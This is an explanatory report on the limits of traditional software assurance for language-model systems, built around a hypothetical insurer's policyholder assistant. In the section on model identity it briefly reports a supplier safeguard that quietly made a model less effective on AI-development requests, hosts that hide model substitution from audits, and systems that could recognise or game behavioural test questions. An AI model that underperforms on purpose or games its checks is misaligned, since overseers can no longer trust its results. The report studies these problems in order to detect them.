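# Why traditional software assurance falls short for AI systems that drift, respond to wording and depend on third-party models

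## What software assurance is and what it takes for granted

Software assurance is the work of gathering enough evidence to justify confidence that a system meets its requirements in the setting where people use it. It developed largely around aircraft, medical devices, railways and power stations, where a software error can kill someone. Its methods suit programs that people write line by line, but fit badly with systems built on language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. The behaviour of such a system can change after release and can depend on how a user phrases a question, and the model inside it often belongs to another company. Whether each step of the usual procedure still works depends on what that step assumes.

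### The vocabulary

The current international vocabulary, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" in a claim. Engineers more often use the word for the work of producing those grounds. In both senses, assurance concerns a specific claim that a system does some stated thing under stated conditions, not the system in general.

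Verification and validation supply most of the grounds for confidence in software. Verification compares each product of development with the one before it, such as the design with the requirements and the code with the design. Validation compares the requirements and the finished system with what its users need. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats two questions that software engineer Barry Boehm proposed in 1984: "am I building the product right?" for verification, and "am I building the right product?" for validation. A payroll program that faithfully implements a tax rule repealed last year passes verification but fails validation.

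An assurance case is a documented argument linking claims about a system to evidence. When the claims concern safety, it is called a safety case. For example, an insurer might claim that its premium calculator never charges more than the published tariff. The evidence might be test records and code review minutes, and the argument would explain why they are enough to support the claim. In *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the US aviation regulator, Holloway and Graydon (2018) also include assumptions, which are statements a case relies on without arguing for them. In their example, an argument that engineers have eliminated every identified hazard assumes that they identified every credible one. ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* standard on assurance cases requires all these parts to be present and connected but sets no requirements on the quality of their contents, so a well-formed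 case can still be bad.

### The conventional procedure

DO-178C, the guidance under which aviation authorities approve software for commercial aircraft, is a demanding example of the procedure. RTCA, an American standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed it in 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts it as one way, but not the only way, to meet the airworthiness rules (*Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*, 2017). DO-178C sets objectives and leaves developers fairly free to choose the activities that meet them, provided the authority agrees.

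The number of objectives depends on the damage a failure could do. A separate safety assessment of the aircraft assigns each piece of software a level. Level E software, whose failure has no effect on safety, has no objectives, and Level D software has 26. Level A software, whose failure could cause or contribute to a catastrophe, has 71, and someone other than the author must do the checking for 30 of them. Scaling effort to risk is also common outside aviation. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, takes a risk-based approach to factory software in *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software*.

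The work starts from written requirements, and the rest of the procedure depends on them. Developers refine what the aircraft needs into high-level requirements for the software, then refine those into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from. Reviewers check that the requirements are accurate, consistent and, from Level C upward, verifiable. According to the FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2007), nobody can complete validation without an established requirements specification. DO-178C takes the system requirements as given, and Holloway and Graydon point out that if those requirements are bad, a team that follows the guidance may correctly implement bad requirements. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 illustrate this problem. The flight-control software was working as its designers had specified when it repeatedly pushed the nose down because of one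 faulty sensor.

Developers then trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that exercise it, and each piece of code back to a requirement, recording these links as they go. A missing link shows that a requirement is unfinished or that some code does something nobody asked for.

People then read the requirements, the design and the code to find errors that no test would show. The FDA counts testing as one of many verification activities, alongside inspections, walkthroughs and analyses of the code. At Level A, an independent reviewer must confirm, among other things, that the source code complies with the low-level requirements.

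Testers derive their cases from the requirements, include abnormal inputs, and run tests on the type of computer used in flight. They write down the expected result of each case before running it. This result serves as the test oracle, the general term for whatever is used to judge whether an output is right. A specification, a person or another program can also serve as the oracle.

Passing every test leaves open what the tests missed, and structural coverage analysis addresses that. Level C requires that the tests execute every statement in the program at least once. Level B requires that every decision in the code has also come out each possible way. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, under which the developer must show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose an insurer's claims program pays if the policy is in force and the loss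 was due to fire or theft. Two tests, one paid and one refused, satisfy Level B for that decision. Level A needs four:

| Policy in force | Fire | Theft | Program pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | yes |
| no | yes | no | no |
| yes | no | no | no |
| yes | no | yes | yes |

The top two rows differ only in whether the policy is in force, and the outcome changes. The same comparison works for fire (top row against third) and for theft (third against fourth). Testing all eight combinations would be more thorough, but the number doubles with each added condition. A decision with 20 conditions has over a million combinations, while the Level A criterion requires a minimum of 21 tests. *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* (Holloway, 2012) traces the criterion to a compromise. The committee wanted full exploration of the logic in Level A software, knew it to be impractical,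 and drew on experience from three aircraft programmes. The paper also explains that coverage analysis, often mistaken for a kind of testing, measures how thoroughly the requirements-based tests exercised the code and exposes code that might contain an unintended function. Level A also requires developers to verify any machine code that they cannot trace back to the source.

All of this evidence applies to one version of the software, and configuration control keeps it tied to that version. Developers label every item, fix baselines, archive what they release, and control which version goes into which aircraft. They also control the tools because, as Holloway and Graydon note, two versions of a compiler (the program that turns source code into machine code) may produce slightly different results from the same source. When someone wants to change approved software, the FAA asks for a change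 impact analysis, which identifies what will change, what the change affects, and what verification it needs. The main part of that verification is usually regression testing, which means rerunning saved tests to find what has become worse.

Some of the software always comes from elsewhere. In supplier qualification, the buyer checks that a component's maker works to an adequate standard, and can show records to prove it, before relying on the component. For software that earlier versions of the guidance covered, the FAA looks at service history, including safety-related difficulties and open problem reports, and expects a plan to resolve them before reuse. The last step is release. The FAA approves software only as part of a specific product, and the approved version then stays the same until someone takes a change through the process again.

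In 2012 Holloway wrote that nobody had attributed a fatal commercial aircraft accident to a software error, and called the evidence for the predecessor of DO-178C quite strong. The later 737 MAX crashes complicate that record, though they were arguably failures of requirements and safety assessment, which DO-178C leaves to other processes. Even a good safety record is weaker evidence for the standard than it seems, because good engineers, cautious airlines and accident investigators also contribute to it. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway concede that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software work, or even what "work" would mean. When they tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind DO-178C, they found that the documents seldom explain why a given set of objectives is sufficient. The committee had broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives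 were necessary, but disagreed about why.

That gap does little harm while a team can carry out every step. But if the team has to skip one, nobody can calculate how much confidence remains, because nobody knows how much each step contributes.

### Six assumptions

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that the classical approach depends on precise specifications, components that engineers understand, and the same outputs from the same inputs. Once a team has validated a system against fixed requirements, the justification largely holds until the next design change or certification cycle. The procedure relies on six assumptions, and ordinary software sometimes breaks each of them.

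1. People can specify the right behaviour beforehand. Requirements, tracing and reviews all depend on this. Commercial projects often fall short of it, because customers find out what they want by using an early version.
2. A test oracle exists. For a premium calculator the tariff supplies the right answer. For a new climate simulation no one has the right answer in advance, so testers compare it with a second program, or check properties that any correct result must have.
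3. The same input gives the same output. Without this, a passed test is a report of what happened on one occasion. Programs that do several things at once can violate it. If two payments reach an account at the same instant, each may read the old balance before the other has written the new one, and one payment vanishes. This might happen once in a million runs, and the tester who repeats the run will see nothing wrong.
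4. The tested inputs stand for the rest. This assumption probably gets less attention than it deserves, since no team tests more than a sliver of the possible inputs. What justifies the leap is the structure of the code. If a program charges one rate to all drivers aged 26 to 69, the same branch runs for all of them, and a test at age 40 with a few at the edges is good evidence about the whole group. Coverage analysis supports the inference by showing that the tests left no branch unvisited. It still fails now and then, as with a date routine that works every day except 29 February.
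5. The released version stays as tested. Configuration control exists to make this true of the code. The surroundings are harder to hold still: an operating system receives an update, a security certificate expires, a database grows to ten times its former size.
6. Someone can inspect the components or vouch for them. Bought-in libraries often arrive without their source code, and buyers make do with a track record and the maker's word.

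Conventional software can break these assumptions too, but an engineer can usually find where it happened. An engineer who suspects the fault behind the vanishing payment can find the two lines that touch the balance and make one wait for the other, after which the assumption holds again. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that traditional safety cases already deal with probabilistic risk and with drift in operation. They think AI changes where and when the uncertainty arises, since developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it. Whether that is a difference in kind remains disputed. One conventional response is to keep such components out. The European railway software standard EN 50716, for example, lists artificial intelligence and machine learning as not recommended at any safety integrity level, the railway counterpart to the aviation levels. An organisation that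 wants to use a language model anyway has to look at how the model produces an answer.

### How a language model answers a policyholder

A hypothetical insurer has an assistant on its website that receives 10,000 questions a week from policyholders about their cover. The insurer wrote the website and holds the policy documents, but a supplier hosts the model behind the assistant on its own machines. One policyholder asks whether the policy pays for a pipe that burst during a five-week holiday. The policy covers burst pipes, but not in homes left empty for more than 30 days, so the right answer is no.

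The insurer's own software first searches the policy documents for passages that resemble the question and selects a few, a step called retrieval. If the search returns the paragraph on burst pipes but misses the one on empty homes, the model will answer without seeing the second. The software then combines the system prompt, which holds the insurer's standing instructions (such as "answer only from the documents supplied"), with the retrieved passages and the policyholder's words. It sends the result to the supplier's endpoint, the network address and model name through which the insurer calls the model.

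The supplier's machines split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and run a calculation on them using the model's weights, typically billions of numbers adjusted during training. The calculation estimates how likely each token in the model's vocabulary is to come next. A sampling step then picks one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The process repeats until the sampler picks a special token that marks the end of the answer.

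Suppose the answer so far reads "Your policy does", and the model assigns a probability of 0.97 to "not" and 0.03 to "cover". About three times in a hundred, the same question with the same documents will get an answer that begins by promising cover. The rest of the answer will usually agree with that beginning, because each new token depends on the ones before it, so the policyholder will read a fluent, consistent answer that is wrong. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the sampler favours likely tokens. It usually works by raising each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescaling the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5, a token that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely. At zero, the sampler always takes the most likely token, but this does not guarantee identical answers from a hosted model. The supplier's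 machines may process many customers' requests together, and the grouping can alter the rounding in the arithmetic enough to change which of two almost equally likely tokens ranks first.

Several steps of the conventional procedure stop working well here, and structural coverage is perhaps the clearest example. The claims program had separate branches for fire and theft, so testers could use coverage to check whether they had tested both. The program that runs a language model executes almost the same code whatever the question is about. A single question about burst pipes would bring statement coverage close to its maximum and provide no evidence about theft. Tracing is little better. A developer can trace the 30-day exclusion to a paragraph in the policy document, but not to the weights that determine whether the model applies it to a five-week holiday. Testers can no longer use the code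 to justify treating the tested questions as representative of the rest, so they have to justify it by how they chose those questions.

The insurer's one requirement for the assistant is that at most 1% of its answers misstate the cover. An answer misstates the cover if it promises payment for an excluded loss, denies payment for a covered one, or gives the wrong limit or excess (the part of a loss that the policyholder bears). At 10,000 answers a week, this allows up to 100 misstatements a week, or about 5,200 a year. An insurer might accept that error rate for questions about cover, but no aviation authority would accept it for Level A software.

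This requirement also differs from those DO-178C handles. If the premium calculator returns one wrong premium, it has a defect that someone can trace and repair. Neither one wrong answer nor fifty right answers in a row is enough to establish whether the assistant meets its requirement. The requirement also applies to every week of operation, long after the insurer has finished testing. The ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary expressly excludes the assurance of services operated and managed on an ongoing basis, and the assistant is such a service.

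## Identifying the system when a supplier hosts the model

Suppose the insurer tests its assistant in March and finds that 0.8% of answers misstate what the policy covers. That figure is still useful in June only if the assistant has not changed in ways that affect its answers. An engineer can check in seconds whether ordinary software has changed, but when a supplier hosts the model, the insurer mostly has to rely on the supplier for this information.

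### How engineers identify ordinary software

The strongest identifier in common use is a hash, a short string that a program computes from the contents of a file. Changing one character of the file gives a different hash, so two people who compute the same hash can be confident they have the same file. Git, which most programmers use to store versions of their code, names each saved version by its hash. Programmers can also attach readable names, such as the branch name "main", which moves to each new version by design, or the tag "release-2", which should stay on one version, although someone can still move or delete it.

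The version number of a downloaded package is only as reliable as the registry that matches the number to a file. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) recounts how a programmer removed a small package called left-pad from the npm registry in 2016, which broke thousands of builds that depended on it. Developers now guard against such problems with lockfiles, which list the exact version of every package a program uses, including the packages those packages need. A hash for each package lets the installer reject a file that differs from the one the developers tested.

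Someone also has to judge whether bought-in software suits its new use. The medical device standard IEC 62304, *Medical device software* (IEC, 2015), has rules for "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP. *Extending SOUP to ML Models When Designing Certified Medical Systems* (Stirbu, Granlund and colleagues, 2021) describes SOUP as ready-made, widely available software that was not developed for use in a medical device. The manufacturer has to write down what it needs the component to do and what hardware the component needs, plan how to integrate and test it, follow the faults its maintainer publishes, and assess the risk of each change. It also has to keep a register of these components. OpenRegulatory's template for that register, *SOUP List (Software of Unknown Provenance)*, shows that manufacturers must identify each component in all three of the standard's safety classes, but must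 specify requirements and follow published faults only in the middle and highest classes. According to FDA's *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices* (2023), a manufacturer that uses off-the-shelf software generally gives up control of the software's life cycle but is still responsible for the safety of the device.

Stirbu and colleagues argue that a third-party machine learning model counts as SOUP (software of unknown provenance) whether the manufacturer installs it as a library, loads it as data or calls it as a service. IEC 62304 does not bind an insurer, but its rules make a fair checklist for a bought-in model, though only some can be fully applied to the assistant. The insurer can write down what it needs from the model and test the connection. It cannot follow published faults in the usual way, because a tendency to overlook 30-day exclusions is unlikely to appear on any supplier's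 list. It can assess a change only if it learns of the change, and it can register the model only under a name the supplier controls. The next edition of the standard may not help much, because the draft from BSI, the British standards body, keeps the SOUP requirements but excludes the data quality of AI software and the validation of its emergent behaviour.

### Why a model name does not fix a configuration

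Much like a branch name in Git, a hosted model's name points to whatever the supplier is running when a request arrives. Besides the weights, that can include instructions the supplier adds to the insurer's own, misuse filters, sampling settings, serving software and hardware. Suppliers update these on their own schedules, often without changing the name.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and the model became unusually agreeable. OpenAI withdrew the update within four days. The model's name did not change, so people who had tested it a week earlier could not tell from the name whether their results still held. Lee and colleagues cite such updates as one reason safety cases for AI cannot assume that the assured configuration stays unchanged.

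Ristea and Mavroudis define the problem precisely. They start from a resolution, a mapping that leads from an identifier to a configuration:

$$r: I \to S \cup \{\bot\}$$

Here $I$ is the set of identifiers, $S$ is the set of possible system configurations, and $\bot$ means that the identifier leads to no configuration. An identifier $i$ has referential stability over a context $C$ if $r(i;c)$ is the same for every observation $c$ in $C$. The context can be a period, a region, a group of users or a combination of these. The shorthand for this is $\text{stable}(r,i,C)$. A claim about the system is bound if

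$$\text{stable}(r,i,C) \ \text{ and } \ r(i) \neq \bot$$

and is otherwise unbound. The second condition matters because an identifier that never leads anywhere satisfies the definition of stability perfectly.

The insurer is therefore claiming both that some configuration misstated the cover in 0.8% of its answers in March and that policyholders who use the assistant in June reach that same configuration. If nobody can check the second part, the claim is unbound, meaning it can't be tied to the system in use, even if the March test was flawless.

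Ristea and Mavroudis call a resolution unstable when one identifier leads to "materially different" configurations, but they do not give a test for what is material. A new graphics chip probably makes no difference to a claim about burst pipes, while a new filter might. Often the only way to find out is to test the answers again, so identity is harder to separate from behaviour than their definitions suggest.

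Ristea and Mavroudis describe three kinds of work that depend on bound claims. One is reproducible evaluation, in which a research group reports how a model behaves and others repeat the test. If the results differ, no one can tell whether the original result was wrong, the methods differed, or the model changed under the same name. The insurer has the same problem if it repeats its own March test in June.

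An auditor certifies a system on one date and expects the certificate to hold until the system changes. If the auditor can't detect changes, they have to repeat the audit on a fixed schedule or treat every later use as possibly uncertified. Regulators faced a similar problem after reports in late December 2025 that xAI's model Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. It remained unclear which version had produced the images and which version xAI had replaced it with.

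Cross-provider equivalence involves comparing a model across two hosts instead of two dates. Several companies may offer a model under the same name, and a buyer may want to rely on tests of one host's version when using another's. The insurer would need the two versions to be equivalent if it moved to a cheaper host after its March test.

### What OpenAI's fingerprints show

The most detailed identifier that Ristea and Mavroudis could find was OpenAI's system_fingerprint, a string sent with each response. In its documentation, OpenAI said the string identified the configuration that served the request, and advised developers to treat a new value as a sign that the system had changed.

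Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these strings, 11,600 for each of six model names. Two were general names, gpt-4o and gpt-4.1, and four were snapshots, dated versions that the supplier offers as fixed. For each measurement, they sent 100 identical requests. They used the same prompt, random seed and account throughout and kept the temperature at zero, so any variation had to come from OpenAI's side.

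Every model name returned many different fingerprints. The steadiest, a May 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, returned 37, and gpt-4.1 returned 223. The most common fingerprint for each name appeared in only 7.2% to 18.8% of its responses. If the insurer had used one of the four snapshots and accepted only responses with that snapshot's most common fingerprint, it would have rejected at least 81% of the responses it received.

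This is good evidence that the field could not serve as a stable reference, but much weaker evidence that the model changed, because Ristea and Mavroudis counted fingerprints and did not compare answers. Two machines with the same weights but slightly different serving software might return different fingerprints and almost always give the same answer. OpenAI has not published exactly what the fingerprint covers. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that even dated snapshots lack a stable enough resolution, but this treats every new fingerprint as a material difference, which the study cannot establish.

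One result counts slightly in favour of snapshots. The general name gpt-4o shared 121 fingerprints with the August 2024 snapshot, which fits OpenAI's statement that it routes the general name to that snapshot. The May and November 2024 snapshots shared none with any other name. If OpenAI were serving one snapshot in place of another, some overlap would be likely. The data come from one prompt and one American account, so they reveal little about other regions or customers. An insurer starting now would have less evidence, because OpenAI has deprecated the fingerprint field and left it out of its newer interface.

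### One name, more than one model

Sometimes a supplier discloses that a second model may answer. Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model on 9 June 2026 with classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests for misuse. If they flagged a request as related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic said that it would tell users each time this switch happened, and that it happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

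The launch announcement describes the switch as automatic, but companies that call the model from their own software have to request it. By default they receive a refusal, according to Anthropic's developer documentation from the launch, *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. The refusal arrives as a successful response instead of an error. If the insurer's software checked only for errors, a policyholder who asked whether the business policy covers a ransomware attack might get a blank reply.

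Switching on the fallback avoids the blank but puts a second model inside the assistant. Suppose Fable 5 misstates the cover in 0.8% of its answers, the fallback model does so in 5%, and 5% of questions go to the fallback. The overall rate is then

$$0.95 \times 0.8\% + 0.05 \times 5\% = 1.01\%$$

and the assistant misses its requirement although the main model meets it comfortably. A test of 500 questions would include only about 25 answers from the fallback, too few to say much about its error rate.

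The insurer can tell which model answered because each response includes the model's name, according to Anthropic's current documentation, *Refusals and fallback*. Customers can name up to three fallback models themselves or let Anthropic choose one based on why the classifier declined the request. Naming them is safer for the insurer, which can then test each one. After a fallback, Anthropic's servers store the choice for about an hour and usually send later questions in the same conversation straight to the fallback model. Those later responses lack the usual marker of a handover, so the insurer has to log the model name for every answer. Testers also need to log it, because the UK AISI, a government institute that tests AI models, offers the fallback as an option in its evaluation tool Inspect, and a tester who switches it on may be averaging the scores of two models.

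A supplier can also change the filters without changing the model's name. When Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July 2026 after a suspension, it added a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. A customer who had measured the refusal rate on coding questions in June would have had to measure it again.

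Another safeguard at the June launch took effect without notifying users. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) describes a policy, set out in the technical document that accompanied the model, of making Fable 5 less effective on requests about developing advanced language models. Anthropic apologised within days and said it would make the safeguard visible. Questions about insurance would probably not have triggered it, but it matters here because a customer's own logs would have shown the right model name and an ordinary response.

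### Checking from outside which model answers

Researchers have mostly studied a more suspicious case, in which a host charges for one model and serves a cheaper one. The risk is greatest with open-weight models, which anyone can download and offer as a service. *AgentProv* (2026) cites a 2025 audit by Gao and colleagues that tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama, Meta's open-weight family, and flagged 11 because their outputs didn't match the distribution expected of the model.

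In such an audit, known as model equality testing, the auditor sends the same prompts to the endpoint and to a trusted copy of the model, then measures whether answers from the same source resemble each other more than answers from different sources. A difference larger than expected by chance suggests that the systems are not the same, but it does not prove fraud. The host may have quantized the model, storing its weights with fewer digits to save memory, or added its own system prompt. *AgentProv* found that an added system prompt alone can cause a text-based test to flag an honest host.

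*API-TAIL* (2026) treats this variety among honest hosts as the central obstacle, especially when a dishonest host diverts only some of the requests. Its test scores each response by

$$z = \frac{s - \mu_T}{\sigma_T}$$

where $s$ is the response's surprisal, a measure of how improbable the claimed model finds the text. $\mu_T$ and $\sigma_T$ are the average and the standard deviation of surprisal when that model writes at temperature $T$. An honest change of settings tends to shift the scores of all the responses together. A substitute model produces individual responses that remain odd whatever temperature the auditor assumes, so the test looks for those. Competing tests that had to tolerate the same honest settings had no power to detect a host that diverted 10% of 200 requests. The method needs the claimed model's own probabilities, which an outsider can calculate for open weights but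 usually not for a closed model.

Small differences are sometimes easy to find. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) compared pairs of hosts that offered the same model at different declared precision, using only the text of eight answers. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, it scored 1.00 for a Qwen model, 0.85 for a Llama model and 0.67 for a DeepSeek model. Each precision came from a different host, so the results cannot show whether the difference came from precision or something else about the host. This hardly matters for the insurer, because in either case tests on one host may not carry over to the other.

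A hosted model is harder to identify when the host tries to hide a substitution. Ristea and Mavroudis cite work by Cai and colleagues, who found tests based on software alone unreliable against subtle substitutions. Part of the reason, according to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), is that models from one family may differ only slightly, and a host can mask the differences with prompts or by editing the output.

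If the insurer buys a closed model directly from its maker, no trusted copy exists outside the supplier. The insurer can only compare the model's current answers with answers it saved earlier, which tests whether the model has changed since then.

### Ways to pin the system down

The available remedies differ in what they cost and in how much the insurer still has to take on trust.

| Remedy | Cost | Trust needed | What it leaves uncovered |
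|---|---|---|---|
| Dated snapshot | Very little, until the supplier retires it | The supplier keeps the model fixed | Filters, serving software and hardware |
| Contract terms | Legal work and bargaining power | The supplier reports its changes honestly | Changes the contract fails to define, and proof of a breach |
| Self-hosted open weights | Machines and specialist staff | The publisher of the weights | How the publisher trained the model |
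| Hardware attestation | Heavy engineering by the supplier | The hardware and whoever runs the attestation system | Suppliers that decline to take part |
| Behavioural fingerprint | Regular test requests | None in an honest supplier's records, but it must not game the test | Small changes, and suppliers that recognise the test |

A contract can cover parts of the configuration that a snapshot omits. For example, the insurer could ask for notice before the supplier changes a filter or a hidden instruction. A small customer may not get such terms, and a supplier that changes its serving software every few days may be unable to offer them.

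Self-hosting is the most reliable way to identify the system, because the insurer can hash the weights and freeze the serving software. But the insurer also becomes responsible for security updates, filters and capacity. A hash proves only that the file is the one the insurer tested. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, point out that downloaded weights can carry hidden backdoors or the effects of poisoned training data. They favour an AI bill of materials, a list of components that also covers where the training data came from and how the developer trained the model. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* likewise calls for more upstream documentation, since many open-source language models would count as SOUP in a medical device.

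Hardware attestation would give a hosted model something like a hash. The supplier runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the machine whose contents the supplier cannot alter afterwards without detection. At start-up, the environment commits to the weights and the serving configuration. The hardware then issues a report that ties this commitment to a signing key, and the environment signs every answer with that key. The insurer could compare June's report with March's without seeing the weights. Ristea and Mavroudis examine two remedies and consider this the only one that withstands a supplier determined to hide a change, provided the supplier does not control the whole attestation system. They add that the infrastructure to manage the keys does not yet exist for AI at commercial scale.

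Attestation might also be too sensitive for everyday use, because a harmless software update would produce a new report just as a real change would. If the 37 to 223 fingerprints per OpenAI name are indicative, the insurer could receive many new reports and still have to work out which changes affected the answers.

A behavioural fingerprint has roughly the opposite weakness. The insurer sends a fixed set of questions and compares the answers with a stored profile, so it detects only changes that affect those answers. The more questions it asks, the more confident it can be in the result. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest publishing some questions, so that others can repeat the check, and keeping the rest private. If a supplier tuned its system to the public questions, the private ones would still reveal a change.

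The sensible choice for the insurer is probably a snapshot with notice terms and a small set of private questions. This would not stop a supplier determined to deceive it, but routine maintenance is a more likely source of trouble, since a supplier has little to gain from deceiving a customer about burst pipes.

### What European law makes suppliers disclose

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to draw up documentation, keep it up to date and make it available to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. The documentation must give those companies a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, though providers may protect their trade secrets. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, but providers have two more years to comply for models already on the market by then.

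Annex XII of the Act sets the documentation's minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date, architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats and maximum sizes, and the type and origin of its training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from this requirement unless the model poses systemic risk, so an insurer that hosts such a model itself may receive less documentation than one that rents a closed model.

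This information would help the insurer choose a model and fill in much of a SOUP register. It would help less in establishing whether the model in June is the same as the one in March. The minimum list doesn't include a hash of the weights, a log of changes to filters or serving software, or anything that identifies the configuration behind a particular answer. Ristea and Mavroudis argue that the Act assumes an audit stays informative until someone declares a change. But the supplier of a hosted model may consider a change too routine to declare.

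### The record the insurer should keep

The insurer controls much of the assistant's configuration and can identify that part as reliably as any other software. The rest of its record is limited to what the supplier discloses.

| Part of the assistant | What to record | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Policy documents and search index | Version and hash | Nothing of substance |
| Website and retrieval software | Git hash and lockfile | Nothing of substance |
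| System prompt and sampling settings | Full text, values and hash | Instructions or defaults the supplier adds |
| Model | Name requested, name returned, snapshot date and host | Whether the weights behind the name are unchanged |
| Filters and fallback | Refusals with their stated reasons, and permitted fallback models | Filter versions and thresholds |
| Serving software and hardware | Region, time, request number and any fingerprint | Almost everything else |
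| Supplier's documents | Dated copies of the documentation, terms and change notices | Changes nobody announced |

The insurer should save one such record for each release of the assistant. For each answer, it should also save the question, the passages the search returned, the model name in the response and the answer. Without the passages, nobody could later tell whether the model misread the paragraph on empty homes or never received it. At around 10 kilobytes a question, 10,000 questions a week come to about 5 gigabytes a year, which costs almost nothing to store. Privacy is a bigger problem than storage. Policyholders will mention illnesses, burglaries and debts, so the insurer will have to limit who can read the records and how long it keeps them.

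The record should also include the fields that the supplier leaves blank, marked as unknown, so that a reviewer does not assume that nothing there has changed. The March result then supports only the narrower claim that on these dates, through this endpoint and with these documents and settings, the assistant misstated the cover in 0.8% of its answers. If the answers look worse in June, the insurer can compare the two records to see whether a change in its own documents, prompt or software could be the cause. If nothing on its side has changed, it will have to ask the supplier whether the weights, a filter or the serving software did.

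## Setting a pass mark and the number of tests

Once the configuration is on record, the insurer can start testing the assistant. It needs a way to tell right answers from wrong ones, and a rule for how many questions to ask and how many wrong answers to accept. The published tariff settled both for the premium calculator, but the assistant writes free text and may get up to 1% of its answers wrong, so the insurer has to work them out.

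### The oracle problem

Some programs produce outputs that nobody can readily check. In 1982, computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called a program "non-testable" if it has no test oracle (a way to tell whether an output is correct) or if using one would be too difficult in practice. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) describes the lack of automatic oracles as a bottleneck. Researchers had spent nearly four decades automating test input generation, but a person often still had to check the outputs. Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 on oracles, and only 56 dealt with testing when no automatic oracle is available.

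Their definitions separate two ways in which an oracle can go wrong. Let $a$ be the record of a test, $D$ the oracle in use, and $G$ the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that is always right. The oracle in use is sound if

$$D(a) \Rightarrow G(a)$$

which means that it never passes a wrong answer. It is complete if

$$G(a) \Rightarrow D(a)$$

which means that it never fails a right one. Barr and colleagues note that real oracles cannot, in general, be both. Checking whether a program crashed, for example, is cheap and rarely fails a good program. But it would pass every fluent answer that promised payment for a burst pipe in an empty house.

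Free text makes the problem severe because a question can have many right answers with few words in common. "No, your home was empty for more than 30 days" and "Burst pipes are normally fine, but five weeks away is too long" are both correct answers to the same question. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a testing guide from the consultancy Thoughtworks, concludes that testers have to check what a response means instead of matching its wording.

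Meaning can be hard to grade too. Suppose the assistant replies that the policy covers burst pipes "subject to its conditions". An underwriter might accept that, while a policyholder five weeks into a holiday would probably read it as a yes. The insurer has to decide how to grade such answers before testing, or graders will treat them inconsistently. It also needs a rule for non-answers. "Please call us" never misstates the cover, so an assistant that said nothing else would meet the 1% limit. To prevent this, the insurer could also require the assistant to answer, for example, at least 90% of the questions that the policy documents settle.

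### Coverage of a neural network

Code coverage reveals little about a model that runs almost the same code for every input, so researchers have looked for a similar measure inside neural networks. A network consists of layers of neurons, small units that each combine numbers from the previous layer and pass on a result. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes neuron coverage as an adaptation of statement coverage. Neuron coverage requires that each neuron between the input and the output is activated by at least one test.

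High neuron coverage is very easy to achieve. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) reports that Sun and colleagues used 25 randomly chosen images to reach nearly 100% neuron coverage of a program that recognises handwritten digits, and that tests with such high coverage can still miss several kinds of wrong behaviour.

*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) sets out stricter criteria modelled on modified condition/decision coverage, the Level A criterion in aviation. One treats each neuron as a decision and the neurons feeding it as its conditions, and requires testers to show that each condition can change the sign of the decision by itself. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) tried this criterion on 200 test sets of 1,000 images each, with varying shares of adversarial images, which are altered to fool the network. A good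 coverage measure should rise with the share of adversarial images, but this one tended to fall, with a correlation of −0.54. This was a small experiment on one network, though the five simpler measures in the main study showed no moderate or strong positive correlation either.

*Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) offers a plausible reason. A condition in ordinary code describes a situation someone cared about, such as a loss caused by fire. Nobody assigns a meaning to a neuron, so researchers can only try to work one out afterwards. A test that activates a neuron may therefore exercise nothing that matters to a policyholder.

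*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) is more optimistic that a detailed view of coverage can help developers understand and debug a network. That may be true for developers who have the weights, but the insurer cannot see inside its supplier's model. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) also points out that the criteria based on the aviation rule assume a simpler type of network and do not apply to attention networks, the type behind today's language models.

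### Substitute oracles

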